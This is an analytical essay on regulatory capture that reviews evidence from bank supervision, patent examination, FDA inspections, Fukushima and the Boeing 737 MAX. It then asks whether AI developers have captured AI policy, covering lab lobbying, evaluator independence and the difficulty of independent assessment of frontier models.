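State-chartered American banks answer to a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors of most of these banks have taken turns examining them, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment, since the schedule, not the bank's condition, determines which supervisor examines it next.

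Examiners grade banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme difficulty). Across 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners' grades were on average 0.095 points worse than state examiners', roughly equivalent to grading one bank in ten a full grade worse. This gap is large because a bank's grade rarely changes; it equals about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, which state examiners partly offset by making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the grade for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

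Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had been tougher on them than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation wider gap in toughness raised that likelihood by 40%, and the gap was also wider in states where more banks failed. These findings suggest that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that this does not prove that leniency caused the failures.

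State supervisors are closer to their banks than federal supervisors are. They work in the same local economy and get part of their funding from fees paid by the banks they examine, and some state departments advertise how accessible they are. But states that lost more examiners to the financial sector were tougher, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hopes of a bank job made examiners lenient. This may be because banks hire good examiners. Measures of public corruption in a state did not predict leniency either, but local unemployment did. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal grades was about 50% larger. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were somewhat closer to the federal standard.

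The study is evidence against one kind of self-interest, but it cannot show whether anyone's beliefs had changed. A state examiner who is lenient with a bank in a recession may be protecting local jobs, obeying a worried governor, or sincerely convinced by the bank's managers that its losses are temporary, and the ratings would look the same in each case. State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks, which pay more in fees, employ more people and are harder to understand. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this fits all of their explanations.

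The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers formal comments on an earlier version. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, so they had some stake in a finding that made federal supervisors look good. But the FDIC, where neither of them worked, was tougher than the states by almost exactly the same amount as the Fed.

### The next job

The clearest evidence that closeness changes decisions comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors and pay far more. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who handled them and to those examiners' later employers.

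Patent examiners who later joined a law firm were 12.6% to 17.6% more likely to grant a patent to the firm that eventually hired them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a specialist group, so they could not have chosen that firm's easy cases. The result also held when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions only with that examiner's other decisions, and accounted for some firms having better applications. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through. Examiners also made a future employer narrow its claims less.

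An examiner might grant a firm more patents because she admires its work, and apply for a job there for the same reason. The extra patents would then reflect a changed, or at least sincere, belief rather than a favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann present three pieces of evidence against this explanation.

First, law firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postcode as her eventual employer were also more likely to get patents from her, by about 5 percentage points, as one would expect if she were keeping her job options open in a city where she hoped to live. Second, the advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector hiring and 16 in strong years. If examiners favored these firms only because they thought well of them, there is no obvious reason the advantage would double when hiring was strong. Finally, examiners who later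 left the patent office were more lenient toward firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed were not.

Examiners who never left did not favour firms from places they knew, though they might have if shared identity alone were enough to sway them. This is a weak test of Kwak's theory, because having studied near a law firm's office is a much looser tie than years of meetings with its staff.

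Self-interest best explains this evidence, but examiners and firms need not have made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. An examiner may simply avoid annoying someone from whom she will soon want a favour. She may even believe that each lenient decision was right, since people readily find reasons for what benefits them. The hiring cycle shows that incentives mattered, but not what the examiner was thinking.

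The study's evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Leaving aside patents granted to future or prospective employers, patents from examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. The examiners may have worked harder on these other patents because they wanted a good job.

### Why bank examiners look different

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online career histories of people who had worked for American bank regulators over about 25 years. They reasoned that if officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer would move to banks when their agency was strict. They measured strictness by the most severe formal actions in each state and year, such as orders to cease a practice or the removal of deposit insurance. More officials moved to the private sector when enforcement was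 strict, and even more people moved into regulation.

Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" account, in which banks hire officials for their knowledge of the rules. Officials would then have a reason to favour complicated rules, which would make their knowledge worth more when they left. This self-interest would make regulation more complex without making it more lenient, though McCarty's model suggests that the industry could still gain from the complexity.

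The finding does not contradict the one about patents. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test is rather naive and could miss distortions at a finer level. If an examiner were strict with nineteen banks but easy on the twentieth, where she hoped to work, her agency would still look strict in their data. Only a study of her decisions bank by bank would catch the favour. The same problem affects research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors, but the researchers could not look at how those prosecutors had treated particular defendants.

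Results also seem to vary by agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent findings with work by Randall and Thomas, who worry more about cultural bias among SEC division heads. It would be unwise to apply a figure from patent law firms to banks, let alone to AI developers.

### What an inspector knows

An inspector may also be lenient with a factory because she does not know what to look for. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) studied the FDA investigators who check that drug factories follow good manufacturing practice. The FDA gives factories only broad guidelines, so its investigators have a lot of latitude.

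An earlier draft by Macher and colleagues covers more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 factories by over 700 investigators across 14 years. After adjusting for differences between factories, products and FDA offices, they found that some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others 20% less likely. If the median investigator sanctioned half of factories, a factory's chance of a sanction could range from 40% to 65% depending on the investigator.

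Training and experience explained part of the variation. Pharma Manufacturing reported, in an account of the project's first results, that investigators with more training found more violations. This makes leniency a less reliable sign of capture, because some lenient investigators had presumably just missed things. It also qualifies the economists' models, because most of them treat the gap between what the firm and the regulator know as fixed, and the FDA could narrow that gap by training its staff.

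Macher and colleagues found that some differences between investigators remained after accounting for training and experience. Temperament, career hopes and sympathy for the industry could all contribute to these differences. The researchers did not set out to measure loyalty, so their study cannot distinguish changed beliefs from self-interest.

### Signs of a changed outlook

Very little research measures how officials see the industry. The best attempt is probably Veltrop and de Haan's survey of supervisors at two Dutch financial regulators, *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014). They found that supervisors who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the financial sector, and that those who identified with it performed supervisory tasks less well. This effect was weaker among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession.

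This finding is close to what Kwak describes, and unlike his experiments it concerns real regulators. Because it concerns past jobs rather than future ones, a simple trade of leniency for employment is a less likely explanation. But people who came from banks may expect to go back to them, and those who identify with the sector may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Poor performance also doesn't necessarily mean leniency, since a supervisor can do the job badly by wasting time on trivial faults.

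The survey is unusual because it studies people who came from the industry. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) note that research on the revolving door between banks and their supervisors has looked almost entirely at officials who want bank jobs. This focus is understandable, since cooling-off rules and newspaper stories concern the same people, but it means that researchers have mostly studied cases where incentives are strongest. That may be partly why there is little evidence on belief.

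Researchers at three American universities studied FDA inspections of medical device makers and found that the risk of a product recall rose by 57% after the same investigator's third audit of a firm, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. The pattern is consistent with investigators becoming too comfortable with a firm to inspect it closely, even without the prospect of a job there. However, the finding rests on rather few visits. The appendix to the study, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, counts 4,767 inspections, of which only 285 were an investigator's third or later visit to the same site. The investigators may have come to trust the firm, or they may have been bored and checked the same things each time. Recalls would also rise with repeat visits if the FDA tends to send investigators back to plants that already worry it, even if nobody's judgement had changed.

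### What insiders told two inquiries

Official inquiries, unlike studies of ratings and grants, can ask officials what they were thinking and read what they wrote at the time.

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why the bank's supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. Beim interviewed staff and reported that they deferred too much to the banks they supervised and were slow to press them on problems. Staff themselves spoke of capture, and one described seeing it set in within three weeks of starting the job.

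However, Beim's findings do not fit cognitive capture neatly. Much of his report is about fear of speaking up. Examiners worried about contradicting their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. An examiner who sees a problem and keeps quiet has not adopted the bank's view of it. Her silence is closer to self-interest, although she fears her own managers rather than the bank's. It is harder to tell from interviews with staff whether the examiners' managers sincerely agreed with the banks.

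The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, which reported in July 2012, had much greater resources. It held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people. Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant had melted down in March 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It said the regulators knew less about the technology than the companies did and had become their captives, reversing the usual relationship between regulator and regulated.

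In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, one of Japan's two main nuclear regulators, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It decided that they did not need to, and asked the power companies to draft the reasons. The companies therefore supplied the reasoning as well as data, whereas a regulator that relies on a company only for data can still reason for itself.

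Lack of information explains less of the regulators' later inaction. The inquiry found that by 2006 both TEPCO and the regulators knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The other main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave no specific instructions to fix the problem.

The regulators had reasons not to tighten the rules. Their agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and stricter rules would have implied that existing plants were unsafe, which opponents could use in court. TEPCO also feared lawsuits and shutdowns. Officials may really have believed that a severe tsunami was too unlikely to worry about, but they also had strong incentives to believe it. The commission's evidence can't show how much those incentives shaped their judgment.

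### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The US House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020.

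The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, does not check every part of a new design itself. American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, so the FAA was partly doing what elected politicians wanted.

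Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the MAX, and it would have owed Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if that training were required. In a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing trim system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this.

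The FAA's knowledge of MCAS then went out of date. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed two kinds of signal to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two signals, leaving it dependent on one sensor. Boeing did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. At about the same time, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

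The FAA failed to combine the information its employees had. Some of its flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version, but key certification engineers and the group that decided on pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

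In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency.

Up to this point, the events can be explained without cognitive capture. FAA officials could hardly have adopted Boeing's view of the low-speed MCAS if they did not know it existed. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for it independently. This is the kind of hidden information Laffont and Tirole had in mind, and the problem was worse because many of the people checking Boeing also worked for it.

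Later events look more like a problem of judgement. After the first crash, the FAA learned much more about MCAS. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, relying on a reminder to pilots about an existing emergency procedure. It assumed, as Boeing had all along, that crews would recognise the fault and respond quickly.

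Officials may have kept the aircraft flying because they shared Boeing's confidence in pilots, because grounding it would have been costly and embarrassing, or because the reminder seemed a reasonable stopgap. The assumption was partly the FAA's own, since the four-second figure came from its guidance. House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those specialists had worked with Boeing too, so contact with the company had not changed everyone's mind.

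### Starting from a disaster

All three inquiries began because something had gone badly wrong, and no one appoints a commission when an industry stays safe. If regulators of safe industries are just as close to the firms they oversee, the closeness that an inquiry finds may have had little to do with the disaster.

If four out of five agencies were very close to the firms they regulate, inquiries into three agencies picked at random would all find closeness about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), with or without a disaster. If only one agency in five were that close, all three inquiries would find it less than 1% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. In *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, repeats a complaint by Carpenter and Moss that critics jump from one embarrassing event to conclusions about an agency's whole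 culture. He also thinks that closeness surely distorts regulators' perceptions over time, but that banking supervision could not work without it.

Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that a tsunami came will read a 2006 warning very differently from an official who had many other warnings to consider. Inquiries are also political, and the committee's Democratic majority produced the House report.

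The inquiries are much better at showing how a particular decision came about. Boeing's 2013 meeting notes and the Japanese regulator's request for ready-made reasons date from years before the disasters. Hindsight can affect how investigators choose and read such documents, but not what people wrote in them. The inquiries are therefore good evidence that a regulator can come to rely on a firm's account without a bribe, though they don't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does.

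Taken together, the evidence supports an effect of incentives much more firmly than an effect on judgement. The patent study comes close to showing that the prospect of a job changes decisions, at least in one agency, while the bank studies found no sign of this. The evidence for an effect on judgement consists of a Dutch survey linking identification with the industry to worse supervision, a pattern of recalls after repeat inspections, and documents in which regulators relied on a company's reasoning or assumptions. All three fit what Kwak would expect, and it would be surprising if none of them reflected a real effect. But no study described here measures an official's beliefs before and after contact with a firm while holding career prospects and knowledge constant, so the size of any effect on judgement remains unknown.

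## Is AI policy already captured?

Critics accuse AI developers of capturing policy in two seemingly contradictory ways. Some say the largest developers promote strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them, much as Stigler would have predicted. Others say the developers weaken or delay rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Both accusations came up again in September 2026, when leading American laboratories asked Congress to regulate them.

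### Shutting out rivals or weakening the rules

Anthropic is the main target of the first accusation. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the testing regime Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours would delay model releases pending approval and put too much power in a few hands. A Fortune column (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them.

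The restaurant comparison leaves out how a rule can favour big firms. If mandatory tests cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of a company's $10 billion revenue but 10% of a challenger's $500 million. The real cost could be far lower, though, and may hardly matter next to the cost of training a frontier model.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for one technology entrench incumbents, because big technology firms are organised well enough to shape them. Dickinson would rely on general law instead, such as liability for harm and penalties for fraud. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout also wants to build on general law, but for a different reason. She thinks AI companies are trying to escape it. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), published by The Capitol Forum, she lists their requests for a block on state AI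 laws, immunity from antitrust law and a new regulator just for AI, which she expects would be easier for them to control than existing regulators.

The evidence of attempts to weaken rules is more direct. An expert quoted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, companies pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped set up a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote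 "industry-friendly policies".

The same rule can give a leading company an advantage over its competitors and protect the public less than a stricter rule would. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. Such a rule costs the leading company almost nothing and forces its competitors to catch up.

### What the laboratories asked for in September 2026

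On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called on the company's behalf for mandatory federal rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. The legislature had already passed all four, so only the governor's signature was still in doubt.

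A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

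The companies' more detailed proposals, from June, differ on two important points. OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to decide whether a company could release them (CSO Online, 2026), while Amodei wanted it to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety in exchange for federal rules (blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*), while Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

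Critics had good reasons to be suspicious. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits the company that is ahead. Rivals that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, which is why an exemption came up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and Teachout says companies can share safety information without one.

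Lehane responds to the charge of shutting out rivals by saying that the rules would not apply to start-ups, and that the laboratories now largely write their own rules, which concentrates power more than public standards would. He adds that safety policy should not become a way to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models are also cheap competition for the companies that sell access to closed ones, and in July Axios had run a story headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A federal bill that restricted open models well behind the frontier would be much better evidence that safety policy was being used to shut out rivals than the request for regulation is.

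Many people with no AI products to sell also asked for regulation. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged the Senate to pass binding safety standards. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the states made a similar appeal a week later. In their letter, the groups insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards, and that states should stay free to go further. OpenAI's June blueprint conflicts with the second demand. Anthropic's position is closer to the groups', though the company would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were strong enough.

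None of this had much effect in Washington. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the White House preferred that the industry police itself. One official there said companies that think the situation is so dire have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". That is a fair challenge, although a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which pairs proposed principles for legislation with voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

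If the laboratories had captured federal policy, they would probably have got more of what they asked for. But a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon, so the laboratories' public statements are weak evidence of what they would accept. Their private comments to Senate staff on particular clauses would be better evidence. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

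### Are the evaluators too close?

If Congress did require independent assessment, critics say the obvious candidates to do it are not independent. Curi reports that people at METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, have drawn criticism for close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI risk. One of the incident's lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

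METR responds that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the laboratories are well suited to testing models.

The answer about money addresses the most obvious form of material capture, but not Kwak's concern, which is about friendship, shared identity and admiration. Loyalty to a laboratory could make an evaluator too lenient, while sympathy with a movement that worries about AI could make one too severe. Researchers could check for either bias by giving the same records to evaluators with and without these ties and comparing their findings.

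Other candidates for evaluating AI systems also have potential conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a government contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Musk suggested that laboratories in the United States and China could review each other's models, which would put competitors in charge of evaluation.

### What policy experts said in early 2024

Wei and colleagues did the most careful research on influence over American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with mostly American experts, who were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

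| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions officials consider. One think-tank expert said companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for regulation. Information management mostly meant withholding facts, such as what was in a model's training data. On status, an expert at an EU think tank thought some politicians echoed executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

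These numbers count how often experts mentioned a channel, so they don't measure its effect. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, even though Wei and colleagues defined capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss, without requiring that the industry intend the harm. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes for finance. The single mention of information overload fits what Tran and colleagues later found in public comments on AI.

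The experts also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. Without agreement on the goal, it is hard to say when policy has moved away from it.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One argued that AI companies had no reason to build moats yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

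The first of those reasons no longer holds. By September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf, so it had a business to protect. Governments have also begun to regulate. When Wei and colleagues held their interviews, the United States, the UK and the EU were not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were getting the US government's approval before releasing their most powerful models, after negotiations with several agencies, as Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* repeats a TechTimes report that five companies were helping to design the thresholds that decide which models need federal scrutiny before release. That report needs confirmation, but if it is right, the companies now have a kind of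 influence that none of the experts described in 2024. These changes are reason to repeat the interviews.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, and say the public should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, job moves between government and industry, hype and "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. This fits the accusation that companies are weakening rules better than the accusation that they are shutting out rivals.

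Birhane and colleagues state in their introduction that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs. That caution is justified because their results depended heavily on which articles they chose. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had compiled because the articles concerned capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of major AI summits and negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

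The labels also depended heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is reasonable but doesn't make the categories more clearly defined.

A more basic problem is that many of the instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, Birhane and colleagues include companies breaking or misreading copyright and privacy law. That may be serious wrongdoing, but a company can break a law without influencing the people who enforce it. The list is a useful guide to what to investigate. To learn whether AI is unusual, researchers could apply the list to the same number of Reuters stories about banks or drug companies.

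### Who framed the Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) comes closer to studying cognitive capture. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American values and American AI companies go together. By Leach's count, industry supplied most of the witnesses, although the paper gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

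The best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He may have adopted the industry's claim without its uncertainty, which is roughly what one would expect from cognitive capture.

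Other examples are weaker because the senator spoke before the industry witness. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle" with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Likewise, Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, while the executive whom Leach quotes warning against China's approach appeared at the fifth. The senators could have already heard these ideas from the industry, read them in newspapers, or thought of them themselves. Comparing senators' statements before and after they met with companies would help distinguish these possibilities.

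### One decision put to the test

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test applies to particular decisions, so it cannot show that AI policy as a whole is captured. The exemption in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, for companies with annual revenue under $500 million is a good decision to test. In a company statement defending the law, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and supported it to protect start-ups, which is more than companies usually admit about their part in a law.

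The test first requires a model of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. One such model is that the law should cover a developer whenever compliance would prevent harm worth more than it costs. Suppose compliance costs a developer $1 million a year. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points for a developer at the frontier, it prevents $3 million in expected harm a year. If it cuts that chance by only 0.03 points for a developer well behind the frontier, it prevents $300,000. The law should then cover only the first developer. A revenue limit separates the two correctly only if developers with low revenue also have weak models, and a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it earns much. The critic can therefore meet this part of the test.

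Showing capture also requires evidence that the exemption moved policy away from the public interest and toward the industry, and Amodei's statement doesn't provide it. The exemption helps smaller companies and leaves Anthropic with the full duties, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Anthropic were shutting out rivals. Anthropic does benefit, since Amodei calls start-ups some of its most important customers, but saving them money need not harm the public.

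The last question is whether the industry's intent and action plausibly caused the shift. Anthropic is on record as proposing an exemption, with the stated intent of protecting start-ups. There is no evidence that it knew of any harm to the public and pursued the exemption anyway. The proposal also doesn't prove that legislators adopted the exemption because of Anthropic, since they had their own reasons to spare small Californian companies.

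Developers did not all get what they wanted from California. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to let companies follow federal and global safety guidelines and to avoid duplicating them in state rules. California imposed its own duties anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that a year later OpenAI was asking the state to add to those duties, and raised the suspicion that this would hold back competitors. Comparing the bill before and after OpenAI's letter would show whether the company won any smaller concessions.

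Two kinds of evidence would settle most of the question about the exemption. Dated drafts of the bill, Anthropic's proposal, and the company's emails with legislative staff would show whether the staff had planned to cover smaller developers until Anthropic intervened. Safety tests on the exempt companies' models would show whether the exemption had exempted any dangerous models. If none of those models is close to the frontier, the exemption has so far done the public little or no harm, and the charge of capture fails regardless of what the emails contain.

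## Do the opacity and speed of frontier AI make dependence worse?

Safety tests on the exempt companies' models would settle little unless outsiders could run them and interpret the results. Both can be hard with frontier AI. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives three reasons why outsiders cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The organisation that runs it may keep it secret, outsiders may lack the skill to read it, or it may have learned from data on such a scale that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow it.

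Company secrecy and regulators' lack of skill are familiar from older industries. Boeing's engineers knew that they had made MCAS more powerful, so the FAA could have learned this from Boeing's files. Legal powers and hiring can reduce both problems, but they won't enable a regulator to learn why a model behaves as it does if its developer doesn't know, a problem that might be called inherent opacity.

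Inherent opacity should in one way make the regulator less dependent, because a firm that does not understand its own product has less private knowledge to exploit. But the regulator still has to make decisions, and when the records are ambiguous it needs someone to interpret them. The firm usually has an interpretation ready, since its staff chose which experiments to run and may have discussed the results for months before any official sees them. If Kwak is right that status and identity influence regulators, they should matter most here, where an official has few hard facts with which to challenge a confident engineer.

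### When both sides are uncertain

In November 2026 METR published a study of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR had much deeper access than outsiders normally get, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

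The answer matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version of METR's study that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the confidential version.

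The threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. Two is near the middle of METR's range, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether the first condition is met. People can also disagree about which earlier period to compare with. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6 times what it was, and a company could argue either way about whether that meets the second condition.

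Anthropic and Cotra disagree only slightly, and Anthropic volunteered a fairly alarming view of itself. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could exploit the same ambiguity in the evidence without hiding or falsifying anything. A regulator who obtained every document would still have to choose between interpretations.

### Testing on the firm's terms

Officials who read only the public version of METR's study also face the older problem of secrecy. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could accelerate other developers, which is a respectable reason because publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to say where the missing evidence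 mattered, but readers have to trust METR on how the evidence supports those conclusions.

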